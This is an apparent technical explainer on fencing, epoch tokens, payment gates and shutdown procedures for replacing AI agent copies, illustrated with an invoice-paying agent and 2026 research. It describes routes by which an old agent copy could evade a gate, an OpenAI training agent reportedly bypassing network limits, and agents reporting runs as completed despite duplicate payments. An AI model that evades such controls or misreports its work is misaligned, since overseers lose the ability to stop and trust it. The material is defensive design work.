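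An operator can sometimes block an old copy without reaching every server, as in RAMCloud, a storage system that keeps data in memory. RAMCloud's *Distributed Leases* calls a server a "zombie" if the system has declared it dead but it is still running. When a recovery starts, the coordinator tells every server it can reach which one it has declared dead, so that backup servers can refuse the zombie's writes. If the coordinator reaches even one of the backups that the zombie needs for a write, the zombie cannot complete that write. If it reaches none of them, it cannot recover the data either, so recovery waits. The invoice company could apply the same principle by requiring every payment to have an entry in one shared ledger. The operator would then need to install the new epoch only at the ledger, whichever gateway the old copy used.

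An older version also needs a new epoch when the company returns to it. If version 7 last ran with token 32, and the company returns to it after the standby has used token 34, version 7 should receive token 35. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* has the same rule for restoring an earlier policy. The policy's old epoch stays invalid, so permissions from that epoch do not become usable again.

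The company also has to decide how much one epoch covers. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for groups of computers that run agents, in which each new epoch cancels every lease and each computer has to obtain a new one. This leaves no outdated leases, but a change affecting one computer interrupts the others. The invoice company could keep separate epochs for payments and reports, so that replacing the reporting agent does not stop payments.

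Experienced operators also get fencing wrong. At SREcon in October 2025, Andrew Medworth of Google gave a talk on systems that choose one server to lead. In the abstract for *Leader Election* (Medworth, 2025), he says he will illustrate fencing with a serious outage of a Google service "which we thought was doing everything right". The abstract does not name the service or the fault, so it isn't evidence that this particular gap caused the outage.

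### Cutting off the old machine

Cluster software, which moves programs from failed machines to healthy ones, often cuts the old machine's power, network or access to storage before it starts a replacement. This method is more direct than tokens and has the large advantage that the services do not have to change.

The cluster software cuts the power by sending a command to a remotely controlled power switch or to a small management computer inside the server. It needs confirmation that the power is off, because an unconfirmed command, like an unanswered health check, doesn't prove that the server has stopped. This method often fails when the company needs it most. If the first data centre is unreachable, its power switch is too, so the cluster software must either leave the standby off or risk having two active copies. Some management computers also draw their power from the server they control,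 so they can't confirm that the server is off when its power supply fails.

Two halves of a cluster may also each treat the other as failed and cut its power. To prevent this, operators usually allow only the side with a majority of votes to cut power. A machine whose power was cut should not restart its agent automatically when the power returns.

Cutting the network means closing the machine's connections at a switch or firewall. The machine keeps running, so engineers can later examine what it was doing. The company needs to know every connection, because the old copy could still make payments through one it missed. Cutting storage access means the storage system refuses the old machine's reads and writes, much as RAMCloud's backups refuse a zombie server's. This protects shared files but does not stop payments, because they don't go through the storage system.

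None of these methods can recall a request that has already left the machine. If version 8 sent a payment request just before losing power, that request may still be in the network or in a queue at the payment service. The service would refuse the late request if the company had installed the new epoch, so operators have reason to use both methods.

| Method | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
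| Waiting for a lease to expire | Accurate clocks and a holder that stops in time | The holder pauses, resumes and acts |
| Epoch check at the service | A service that can store and compare epochs | A service misses the new epoch or loses its record |
| Cutting power | A reachable switch that confirms the power is off | The fault that isolates the machine also isolates the switch |
| Cutting the network | Control of every connection | One connection stays open, or a message is already on its way |
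| Cutting storage access | Storage that can refuse a particular machine | The effect does not go through that storage |

To keep both data centres working during a network failure, the company would have to give each one an exclusive share of the budget beforehand. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that two sides that cannot communicate cannot both safely draw on the same unallocated budget. The company could assign half the suppliers to each data centre, with a separate epoch for each half. Both could then continue paying, but neither could take over the other's suppliers without the fencing steps above.

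### A gate in front of the bank

The company can add an epoch check to its own payment service, but it cannot change the bank's software, which may accept any request with the right key. If the payment service holds the only bank key, it can refuse requests with outdated tokens before they reach the bank.

The gate must not allow the epoch to change between checking a payment and submitting it. Suppose the gate finds token 33 current and prepares the message to the bank, but the company then installs epoch 34 and activates the standby. If the gate still sends the message, the bank receives a payment from the old copy after that copy has lost its authority. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines this kind of error in systems where a language model approves actions. It distinguishes whether an action is acceptable when checked from whether the approval is still valid when the system applies it.

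The gate can prevent the error by locking its epoch while it handles a payment.

```
Gate, for each payment request:
    lock the epoch against changes
    if the token is invalid or its epoch is not current:
        unlock and refuse
    if this payment ID is already in the record:
        unlock and return the recorded state
    save "sending" with the payment ID and token
    if the save fails:
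        unlock and refuse
    send the payment to the bank
    save the bank's answer
    unlock
```

Several payments can share the lock, but an "install 34" message has to wait until they all finish. The gate confirms the new epoch only after that, so if the bank takes five seconds to answer, the changeover may take five seconds longer.

This lock must not expire. If it did, the gate could freeze after checking token 33, lose the lock, and send the payment when it resumed, as a paused copy can. With a lock that doesn't expire, a frozen gate never confirms epoch 34, and the standby stays inactive. The company then has to cut the gate's power or its connection to the bank, or have the bank disable the gate's key. Cutting off a machine is therefore still useful in a system with tokens, because the bank cannot check the gate.

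If a gate with a bank key is in a data centre that loses contact with the company's control systems, the company can neither install a new epoch there nor switch the gate off. Gates are safer at a site that the company can still reach when either data centre is isolated. If the company runs several gates, they need one shared record of payment IDs, or two gates could each accept the same payment as new.

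### When the gate crashes during a payment

The gate and the bank keep separate records, so no lock at the gate can make both change together. If the gate crashes after saving "sending" but before saving the bank's response, its records will not show whether the payment went through.

Saving the record first at least separates the uncertain payments from the safe ones. *PACE* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, requires the record to be saved before any outside call, so if the record is missing, the call was never sent. A record kept only in memory would disappear in the crash, and recovery could then repeat a completed payment. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* has a similar rule and treats a failed write to the log as a refusal.

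| What the record contains after the crash | What it means | What the gate may do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The gate never sent the payment | Accept a new request from the active copy |
| "Sending", without an answer | The bank may or may not have received it | Block the invoice until the bank settles the question |
| The bank's answer | The outcome is known | Return that answer to anyone who asks again |

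If the bank recognises payment IDs and promises to carry out each payment only once, the gate can resend the payment with the same ID. If the bank only lets the company look up payments, a "not found" result doesn't rule out the payment going through later, because the original message may arrive after the lookup. If the bank offers neither, a person has to hold the invoice until the bank's statement shows whether it was paid.

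The new epoch does not settle the matter either. Zhu and Wang stress that an epoch controls which new requests a gateway accepts and is never evidence that an earlier effect did not happen. In their example, two workers share a budget for two paid actions. Worker A sends a payment, but the reply is lost. The controller assumes that A is dead and returns its share to the budget. Worker B, which has already used its own share, spends the returned share as well. A's payment then completes, so three payments have been made on a budget for two. Zhu and Wang therefore keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is authentic evidence of the outcome. If none ever comes, the share is permanently lost. The standby should likewise leave invoice 501 alone until there is authentic evidence of what happened to it.

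The agent should not decide whether to retry. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) notes that an agent may repeat a call after an ambiguous response or a lost acknowledgement, because the caller cannot know whether a timed-out operation took effect. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), runs with a deliberate fault produced duplicate effects 20 percent of the time with GPT-6 Sol and 23 percent with Claude Opus 5.5. When the calling software retried automatically, the rate was 49 percent for both.

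In one experiment, 1,279 runs contained at least one duplicate. The agents reported 90 percent of these runs as completed, and in 80 percent they also listed no operation as uncertain. A manager who read only the agent's report would usually have had no reason to look for a second payment.

Giving the agent better information helps only partly. When the researchers let agents check the true current state before acting, 18 percent of the faulted runs still had duplicates with both models, because the check could not detect requests still in transit. When it could, the share fell to 12 percent. The paper treats this as the best that any rule on the caller's side could achieve. To do better, the company needs a check at the receiving end, such as the gate's record of payment IDs or the bank's own.

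### Why a token also restricts a model that tries to continue

The examples so far involve accidents, but the old copy might also keep working deliberately, perhaps because it treats the changeover as an obstacle to clearing the backlog. A lease that the copy enforces on itself would not stop it, and neither would a rule like RAMCloud's, under which a server is supposed to stop serving requests when others report it dead. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), the issuer withdraws temporary permissions when their lease ends, so the agent does not have to cooperate. An epoch check at the gate does not depend on the agent's cooperation either. The gate compares 33 with 34 and refuses, however often version 8 resends its request and however good its argument for paying.

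The epoch check works only if the old copy cannot forge a token. An epoch is an ordinary number, so a copy that was given epoch 33 can guess that the next is 34. The issuing service should therefore put the epoch inside the signed token it gives each copy. The gate verifies the signature and checks that the request comes from the copy named in the token.

LeaseGuard's first version identified a resource's owner only by the task's identifier, so it accepted a request with a matching identifier even when a different user had sent it. In a test, a request with a forged identifier displaced the task that owned the resource. The next version compared both the task and the authenticated user, and refused the same request.

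Zhu and colleagues also compared their gate with written instructions. They gave two small models, with 0.6 billion and 2 billion parameters, 60 situations in which a new task conflicted with a healthy existing one. With instructions to preserve the existing task, the models still destroyed it in 73.3 percent of runs. With the gate they never destroyed it, and they completed the requested task in 91.7 percent of runs, compared with 95.0 percent under instructions alone. A simple lock that made requests take turns, without recording who owned what, was no better than no protection. Because the models were small and chose from fixed lists of actions, the main experiment provides little evidence about whether the gate would stop a capable model searching for a way round it.

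A model trying to get around the gate might find another bank key. It might also ask the issuing service for a new token, and this would work if the service does not check for a current activation. It might even change the gate's settings or the authority record, so the machines that run the copies should not be able to write to either.

The old copy could also cause payments through the new one. If version 8 can still add invoices to the queue, the standby may read and pay them with token 34. The gate would accept those payments because the authorised copy sent them. When the company installs a new epoch at the gate, it should also install that epoch at the invoice queue, so that the queue refuses the old copy's entries.

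## Switching off a copy that has been working

An epoch check rejects anything version 8 sends after the company has replaced it, but it doesn't stop work that version 8 had already passed to other systems. In months of service, version 8 may have scheduled payments, asked other agents to query invoices, set timers, and exchanged its token for longer sessions. Leftover work is the tasks, messages, timers, derived credentials and prepared operations that outlive the copy that created them. A copy that has never run has no leftover work, so the company only has to keep it from starting. To switch off version 8, the company also has to find out what it started and decide what to do with each item.

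Prepared operations are the most dangerous kind of leftover work because they can run without further action from the copy. If version 8 has scheduled 25 payments for the end of the month, the payment service will send all 25 even if the company deletes version 8's weights. A task passed to another agent can also continue, since that agent runs on its own server with its own credentials.

### What each sign of a stop shows

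Operators usually rely on a reply, a status page or a log entry to conclude that an agent has stopped. In their paper on revocation for long-running agents, Zhu and Wang compare what such observations establish. The table applies their comparison to version 8.

| What the operator sees | What it shows | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A "cancelled" reply | The system running the task received the request and may have acted on it | A tool call already under way finishes, and tasks passed to other agents continue |
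| An ended process | That process will do no more work | Queue messages, timers and scheduled payments take effect without it |
| A revoked token | The issuing service no longer accepts that token | Sessions derived from it stay open, and services complete work they have already accepted |
| A closed service | That service refuses version 8's requests and has accounted for everything it accepted earlier | A message on its way to another service causes an effect there |

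A cancellation reply is weak evidence that a task has stopped, because the main agent protocols, MCP (which connects agents to tools) and A2A (which connects agents to one another), define cancellation as a request. The effect of a cancellation depends on how far the task has progressed. The recipient can drop a task that is only proposed, but an accepted task may already be queued, a running task may have passed on credentials, and a nearly finished task may reach its commit point before the cancellation arrives.

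Even when several signs indicate that a copy has been shut down, an action it started can still go through. Suppose version 8 reserves money for invoice 501 and queues an instruction for a payment worker to release it. An engineer cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes version 8's token, and sees its process end. A minute later, the worker reads the instruction and pays the invoice with its own key. Deleting the worker would prevent this, but it would also stop payroll if the same worker handles it.

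### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

The company's engineers would probably stop version 8 with the controls in their agent framework, the library of ready-made code on which they built the harness. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested such controls in six open-source frameworks. An operator would expect four things of them:

- No action that needs approval happens while a person is deciding.
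- A rejected action never happens.
- A resumed task does not repeat an action.
- Nothing more happens after the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout.

Khan argues that the controls' names and documentation imply these rules, although no framework formally promises them.

The test programs, which Khan calls probes, used no language model, so the outcome depended only on the framework and the programming language it ran in. Ordinary functions replaced tools, and each wrote a line to a log at its commit point. Khan decided in advance which log entry would count as a failure. He ran every probe in at least three separate environments and got the same results.

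| Framework | Effect during an approval pause | Repeated effect on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
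| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not applicable or not tested | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes, and it reports the timeout only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cancellation results depend on how the developer wrote the tool. A tool that has to wait for an answer often runs on a worker thread, a separate line of work inside the program. When the task was cancelled, the program stopped waiting for the thread, but the thread kept running. In three of the Python frameworks, Khan also tested tools that the framework could interrupt, and there cancellation prevented the effect. In LangGraph.js, even tools of that kind finished their work. If the invoice agent pays through an ordinary bank library on a worker thread, an engineer could see "cancelled" on the screen seconds before the payment goes out.

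Timeouts varied most. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout in the releases tested, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not let a developer attach its timeout to a tool it cannot interrupt, which avoids the problem.

Resuming a task is risky in both versions of LangGraph because they restart the interrupted step from its beginning, repeating any action that came before the approval request in that step. If an engineer pauses version 8 and later resumes it so that it can finish, it could pay an invoice twice. The three frameworks without this fault store the results of completed work and reuse them.

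All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action had the approval fault. When an agent takes several actions in one step, the frameworks run them as parallel branches, and an approval request pauses only its own branch. Khan tested this on 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 that LangGraph had scheduled for later steps. Developers can therefore protect an action by putting it after the approval request on the same branch.

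Khan also tested Temporal, which records each completed step of a long job so that a restart does not repeat it. This prevented repeated effects, but the other three problems remained. One tool carried out its effect after the cancellation when it sent Temporal no regular progress signal, but stopped in time when it sent one.

### How often models set off the fault

A model triggers the approval fault when it proposes an action that needs approval together with another tool call. Khan ran five models on ten tasks, 100 times each. GPT-4o proposed this combination in 14 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent. Llama 3.3 70B almost never did so through one provider but did in 8 percent of usable runs through another, so the rate depends on more than the model.

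Khan then connected four models to unmodified LangGraph and ran each of the three tasks most likely to produce these plans 100 times per model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the action happened while the system was waiting for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama for 56, Claude for 26 and DeepSeek for none. The action happened every time a model proposed the plan. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300). In a separate demonstration, the action was a real web request, which arrived about half a second before the rejection.

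The 215 runs do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Khan selected the tasks for the purpose and built the workflow with the approval request on one branch and the action on another. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks written by other researchers, GPT-4o and Claude usually made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained an action needing approval also contained a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches, and it did so in all 500 runs of tasks that called for two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying people.

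Khan found 13 public user reports of related faults. One describes a LlamaIndex task that ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. None describes an action taken while someone was deciding whether to approve it, although an operator might not notice such an action.

### SoundGate, a gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is a gate called SoundGate. The harness sends it the run's identifier, a key that names the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies its rules in a fixed order.

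```
SoundGate, for each proposed action (run, key):
    if an operator has cancelled the run: refuse
    if the gate has already released (run, key): refuse as a duplicate
    if a person has rejected (run, key): refuse
    if the action needs approval: hold it until a person decides
    otherwise: record it as released and let it proceed
```

A worker thread may keep computing after a cancellation, but the gate refuses the action when the thread submits it. The duplicate check works only if repeated attempts have the same key, such as "pay invoice 501". A random key for each attempt would let repeats through. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate, it blocked all the unwanted actions.

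Khan checked the rules with a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events, and found no violation in about 75 million states of a simplified model with up to four runs and three keys. A machine-checked proof extended the result to any number of runs and keys. To test whether the actual program matches the model, Khan ran 12 million random operations on both and found no difference, though this test could have missed one. Testing and checking also exposed two bugs, including one that let the gate release the same action twice.

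The gate adds about a millisecond to each write, and Khan reports that it can admit around 12,000 actions a second while saving its records to disk. The invoice company needs only one action admitted every three seconds, so the gate is fast enough for it.

All of this depends on complete mediation. Developers have to wrap each tool so that it checks the gate before acting, and a tool they forget to wrap acts without that check. Khan therefore used operating system rules that block the tool's process from every network address except the gate's. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach an outside service. Network rules don't cover shared files, so version 8 could still add a line to a payment file that another program uploads to the bank each night. Khan prevented this by also restricting what the process may write.

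SoundGate alone is not enough to switch off version 8. Cancelling a run blocks only that run, so if a forgotten timer restarts version 8 under a new run identifier, the gate will treat it as a new run. SoundGate also checks for duplicates only within a run, so it would accept a second payment of invoice 501 from a later run. The company still needs an epoch that covers the whole copy and a record of payment IDs that covers every run.

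### Shutting down with three possible answers

A gate can refuse new requests, but it does not show whether any of version 8's work remains in other services. Zhu and Wang's shutdown protocol is meant to determine that. It withdraws one grant of authority everywhere. For the invoice company, that grant is version 8's permission to work under epoch 34. The protocol ends by reporting the result as quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

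The company first writes a permanent record that epoch 34 has ended. In the same operation, it fixes two lists: the services and message channels that version 8's work could reach, and the messages already sent under epoch 34. From then on, the issuing service grants no new authority under epoch 34, and other agents cannot pass such authority on. The payment service may still accept version 8's requests because it has not yet received the change.

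Next, every service on the list installs a fence. Each service refuses any request under epoch 34 that comes after the fence in its own log. Once the fence is in place, the service writes a receipt for each request it accepted earlier that is still unsettled. The receipt identifies the action, the authority behind it, and its position in the log. Because each service compares only entries in its own log, the services do not need synchronised clocks.

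The company then accounts for every leftover task, timer, credential and prepared payment. Each has to be stopped, refused, expired, moved to another authority, or shown by a receipt to have been accepted before the fence. Suppose version 8 and the finance director had each approved the monthly rent. If the payment needed both approvals, it has to stop. If either was enough, it can continue, provided the company moves it to the director's authority in a single recorded step and leaves the amount and recipient unchanged. Similarly, a payment worker that also serves payroll can stay in use.

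Messages in transit need a separate check. The invoice queue may report that it has nothing left to send, and the payment service that it has nothing left to process, while one message is travelling between them. The protocol therefore requires three lists to match:

S = T = R

S contains the messages that services recorded as sent, T is the list the company fixed when it ended the epoch, and R contains the messages that a service recorded as accepted, refused or expired. The company compares individual messages because the totals could match even if one message was lost and another was duplicated.

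Each service signs a report, and a separate program combines the reports into an answer.

| Answer | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not quiescent | There is evidence of remaining work or of an effect accepted after the fence | A timer set by version 8 is still active |
| Indeterminate | No remaining work is known, but some evidence is missing or contradictory | One gateway has not confirmed its fence |
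| Quiescent | Every service has reported, every item has an outcome and the three lists match | All services have accounted for version 8's work |

If any work is known to remain, the answer is "not quiescent", even if other reports are missing. If a service can neither list the work it holds nor refuse it, the answer is "indeterminate", because evidence from the other services cannot show whether that service still holds work. Waiting longer never changes either answer to "quiescent". A "quiescent" answer rules out new effects under epoch 34 but does not undo payments that a service had already accepted.

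Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never wrongly returns "quiescent" as long as nine assumptions hold, including complete mediation, a complete list of services, and records that nobody can forge. If a service never responds, the shutdown may never reach that result.

The researchers tested the protocol in 17 cases, using a worker process and a simulated service on one machine. In the most informative cases, the same kind of late effect reached the service under different conditions. The service accepted the effect in both cases with only a cancellation, and when the researchers had ended the epoch but installed no fence. It refused the effect in both cases with a fence, after a restart, and when a program had loaded its records before the shutdown. The fence therefore determined whether the service accepted the effect. The result was "indeterminate" in two cases with missing evidence and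 "not quiescent" in two with a remaining task or message.

All 17 outcomes matched what Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker agreed with those outcomes and rejected all 44 traces (records of test runs) that the researchers had altered. They had recomputed the hashes after each change, so the checker had to find the contradiction in the recorded events. The researchers ran these small tests themselves, without a real bank, queue or agent platform. The tests show that the programs follow the protocol, but not that outside services can supply the evidence it needs.

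### An automatic stop that did not fire

A shutdown procedure helps only if somebody starts it promptly. On September 20, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its network restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began looking at it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

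With the same delays, version 8 could make 360 payments before anyone looked at the alert and another 3,000 before anyone stopped it. The long delay came after a person saw the problem, so a faster alert would have helped little. The company should decide in advance who may stop version 8 and what happens if that person hesitates. For example, the gate could close five minutes after an alert unless the reviewer records a reason to keep it open. A false alarm that took another five minutes to clear would delay about 100 invoices. The monitoring system should also check that payments stop after a stop order and call a person if they don't.

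OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On October 23 the company said it had resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved.

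Customers who run agents on OpenAI's models can also wrongly assume that an alert stops the agent. *Misalignment monitoring*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, explains that setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping. Whether OpenAI can block a conversation depends on how the customer's program sends its requests. For some types of request it can only send an alert, and it does not monitor others at all. Even after a block, the customer's program may still hold tool calls from earlier answers. OpenAI tells developers to carry out no further actions from that conversation, not to retry automatically, and to keep the request identifiers and tool calls.

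### A shutdown procedure for version 8

Suppose version 8 has been paying the wrong suppliers, and the company wants to withdraw it from both data centres. It can proceed in this order:

1. One named person on duty orders the stop and records the time. Starting a copy may need two approvals, but waiting for a second approval here would let out 20 more payments a minute.
2. The company ends epoch 34 and fixes the lists of services and messages. It installs epoch 35 at the payment service and the invoice queue, and gives no copy a token for it. At services that cannot check epochs, such as an outside mail provider, it blocks version 8's account. Staff disconnect any gateway that doesn't confirm the change.
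3. Finance staff ask the bank to cancel any wrong payment that it can still cancel, because the deadline may pass during the later steps.
4. Engineers remove version 8 from the lists used by the failover controller and the automatic scaler, and close its other triggers. If they ended the active copy first, the controller would start the standby, which has the same fault.
5. They save version 8's logs, memory, run identifiers and unfinished tool calls. They then cancel its tasks and end its processes in both data centres.
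6. They revoke every credential issued to either copy of version 8, including sessions derived from earlier tokens.
7. They list the leftover work at every service, including tasks passed to other agents, and record an outcome for each item.
8. They match the messages sent under epoch 34 with their recorded outcomes.
9. Finance staff compare the payment service's records with the bank's and settle each payment that version 8 had submitted.
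10. Somebody who did not carry out these steps reviews the evidence and records one of the three answers. Unless the answer is "quiescent", a named person stays responsible for the open items. The fences stay in place whatever the answer.

The order limits the damage from a mistake in the later steps. Once the services have installed their fences, a process that takes ten minutes to end can waste computing time but cannot make a payment through the gate. Saving the records before ending the processes matters because the harness may keep its list of unfinished calls only in memory.

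Some payments will be on their way to the bank when the company installs the new epoch. At 20 payments a minute, if the bank takes five seconds to answer, there will be about 1.7 of these on average (20/60 × 5). The gate finishes them before it confirms epoch 35, so they count as accepted before the fence. The table covers all the payments that version 8 may have left behind.

| Where the payment is | What the company does | How it affects the answer |
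|---|---|---|
| In the invoice queue | Holds it until staff have checked it for the fault | None once it is stopped or moved to another authority |
| In the payment service, scheduled for later | Blocks it, and finance staff approve it again if it is correct | None once it is stopped or moved to another authority |
| Marked "sending", with no answer from the bank | Blocks the invoice until the bank confirms what happened | Indeterminate until then |
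| Accepted by the bank for a later date | Asks the bank to cancel it if it is wrong | Accepted before the fence, with a receipt |
| Paid | Asks the recipient to return the money if it is wrong | Accepted before the fence, with a receipt |

The payment service should check the epoch both when it accepts a scheduled payment and when it sends it. Without the second check, the 25 month-end payments would still go out under the authority that version 8 had when it scheduled them. If version 8 scheduled them at the bank instead, no fence at the company can stop them. The answer could then be "quiescent" while 25 wrong payments wait at the bank, so finance staff should contact the bank as soon as the gate is closed.

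## Changing over between copies in failover and rollback

After the company stops version 8, no copy pays invoices until the standby takes over in a failover or an older version takes over in a rollback. In both cases, the company has to end one copy's authority and authorize another, and the order of these steps matters if something fails between them.

### Fencing first or activating first

Suppose the company activates the standby and then needs 30 seconds to fence the first copy at every gateway. If the first copy is still running, both copies can pay during those 30 seconds, and at 20 payments a minute the first copy could make ten unauthorized payments. If the company instead fences the first copy before activating the standby, neither copy can pay for 30 seconds, and ten payments are late.

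The order matters more if the changeover program crashes halfway and nobody notices for an hour. Activating the new copy first would leave two active copies, and the old one could make 1,200 duplicate payments, which the company would have to ask suppliers to return one by one. Fencing the old copy first would leave no active copy and 1,200 late invoices, which the company could pay once it finishes the changeover.

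Activating the new copy before stopping the old one can be reasonable when the work has no outside effects. In *Belayer* (2026), a system that keeps AI training going when a worker process fails, a standby process detects the failure, checks its hardware, gets ready, and replaces the failed worker in the router's list. The router then sends it the waiting requests. The control software ends whatever remains of the old worker only after this handover. These workers compute model output, so an old one that runs a little longer mostly wastes computing time, whereas an old copy with access to the bank could pay suppliers.

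*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design that controls which program may change an agent's lasting records. It fences the old program, removing its right to change the records, before giving that right to the new one. If the intended successor fails, the operator can name another under a higher epoch, while the records stay closed to both the old program and the failed successor.

Zhu and Wang combine the two acts in a single commit, a change that the database saves completely or not at all. Every gateway must check each payment against the same ledger, so the old copy can make payments only before the commit and the new copy only after it. The invoice company's eight gateways each store their own epoch, so the company has to fence the old copy first unless it moves the epoch into a shared ledger.

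Even with a single commit, payments pause briefly. In Zhu and Wang's prototype, the ledger first reserves the old copy's remaining authority for its successor and from then on rejects new payments from the old copy. The prototype has no timer to release the reservation, so if the successor failed its last check, payments would stay stopped until somebody intervened.

### Authority across versions

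Replacing one copy with several can also give the successors more permissions together than the original had. Zhu and Wang illustrate this with an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and run as one copy. The agent can modify its own software, and it produces two successors, both with harmless changes. If a rule is applied to each successor separately, each gets the full permission because each stays within the limit of 100. Together they can spend 200 units and run as two copies. Other kinds of permission can also combine. If one successor can read confidential data and the other can send messages outside the company, together they could send the data out, which nobody had authorised.

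Zhu and Wang's rule counts all the copies together:

spent so far + what the active copies may still spend ≤ the original limit

If the agent has a limit of 100 units and has spent 60, its successors have to share the remaining 40, for example as 25 and 15. If each received a new limit of 100, total spending could reach 260. Stopping a copy does not restore the units it spent. In one of the tests, a copy had used 90 of its 100 units, and its successor could use only 10.

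The ledger also enforces the rule that a restored version needs new authorisation. It gives each holder of authority a new serial number, which is part of the holder's identity. A restored version 7 is therefore a new holder, even if its files are unchanged, and an approval issued to its old identity does not match the new one.

Zhu and Wang tested their prototype on 32 decisions whose correct answers they had fixed beforehand, and it got all of them right. In 24 of them, they changed one of six parts of an agent, such as its code or memory rules. The prototype allowed the 12 changes that kept or reduced the agent's powers and denied the 12 that increased them or weakened a control. In the other eight, it allowed an ordinary replacement and a fresh grant from outside, and denied six abuses, including giving two successors the same budget, reusing an old approval after a rollback, and letting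 a copy approve itself.

A simplified rule that checked each successor separately got 29 of the 32 cases right. It failed on the copied budget and on two cases that depended on a copy's ancestry, so a company could use such a rule for months before a changeover revealed one of these errors. A rule that required identical files got only 18 right because it rejected every harmless change.

Zhu and Wang tested crashes by ending the program at 16 points while it was saving one changeover. After a restart, the ledger was in the complete earlier state in 12 cases and the complete later state in 4. It never showed two active copies or none. In the 12 earlier states, the old copy's authority was still reserved for the successor, so somebody would have to finish or cancel the changeover before payments could resume. The tests used files on one machine, so they provide no evidence about a ledger spread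 over several machines.

The proofs depend on ten assumptions, including complete mediation, authentic records and durable storage. The ledger must also record every successor of every copy, and approval must come from someone the new copy does not control. Spending records must never revert to an earlier state. If staff restored the ledger from yesterday's backup, the money spent today would become available again. The proofs do not guarantee that a successor ever becomes active, so a ledger outage can leave the company with no copy that can make payments.

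### A failover procedure

The table covers the case where the first copy of version 8 holds epoch 33, the standby is stored on its own machine's disk, and two people have approved the standby's use in advance under stated conditions.

| Step | State before | State after | Who may approve it | If the system crashes here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the failure | First copy active, standby off | The same, with an alarm on record | No approval needed | Nothing changes |
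| 2. Load and test the standby | Standby off | Standby running, with no tasks and no payment token | Failover controller, under the advance approval | The first copy keeps its authority, and the controller loads the standby again |
| 3. Record the decision to give epoch 34 to the standby | Gateways accept epoch 33 | The same, with the decision saved | Failover controller or the person on duty | The controller finds the decision after a restart and continues |
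| 4. Install epoch 34 at the gateways and the invoice queue | Gateways accept epoch 33 | No copy can pay | Step 3 covers it | Some gateways may still accept the first copy, but the standby has no token yet |
| 5. Give the standby its tasks | Standby has no tasks | Standby has a list of unpaid invoices | Step 3 covers it | The controller discards the list and builds it again |
| 6. Issue the token for epoch 34 | No active copy | Standby active | Issuing service, after it finds the decision from step 3 | The standby requests its token again |
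| 7. Settle uncertain payments and switch off the first machine | Uncertain invoices blocked | Each invoice has a known outcome | Finance staff for the payments, engineers for the machine | The invoices stay blocked, and the gateways still refuse the first copy |

The standby loads its weights before the fence because loading takes longest and, if the alarm was false, the first copy can keep paying invoices in the meantime. The standby receives its tasks after the fence. A task list drawn up earlier would soon be wrong because the first copy could still pay invoices on it.

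If the standby fails after step 3 and the company chooses another copy, that copy needs epoch 35, because reusing 34 would give two copies the same number.

### What a restored agent may repeat

To continue the first copy's work, the standby needs a checkpoint, which is a saved record of the agent's progress on its tasks. Checkpoints can be misleading because restoring one returns the agent to an earlier state but does not reverse what has happened in the outside world. For example, if the first copy pays invoice 501 and crashes before recording the payment, the latest checkpoint shows the invoice as approved but unpaid, and the standby pays it again.

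Saving the record before paying causes a different error, because the restored agent can skip a payment that was never made. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 workflows that each performed one lasting outside action, and caused a failure between the action and the saving of its record. Of these workflows, 90 recovered wrongly when the action came first, and 93 did when the record came first. For the 30 payment workflows, the figures were 28 and 29. The researchers caused a badly timed crash every time, so these rates do not show how often such crashes occur. Preventing these errors requires something outside the checkpoint, such as the gate's own record of each payment.

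A bank that checks for repeated payment references may not catch the duplicate either. In the *ACRFence* experiment, an agent paid through a simulated bank that made this check. After a restore, the agent made up a new reference for the same payment, so the bank treated it as a new transaction. This happened in all ten trials with a restore, while ten trials without one produced no duplicates. The invoice company can avoid this by having the gate build the reference from the supplier and invoice number.

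The same experiment tested single-use approvals. A service that checked only an approval's signature accepted a used approval in both attempts after a restore. A service that kept its own list of used approvals refused every attempt.

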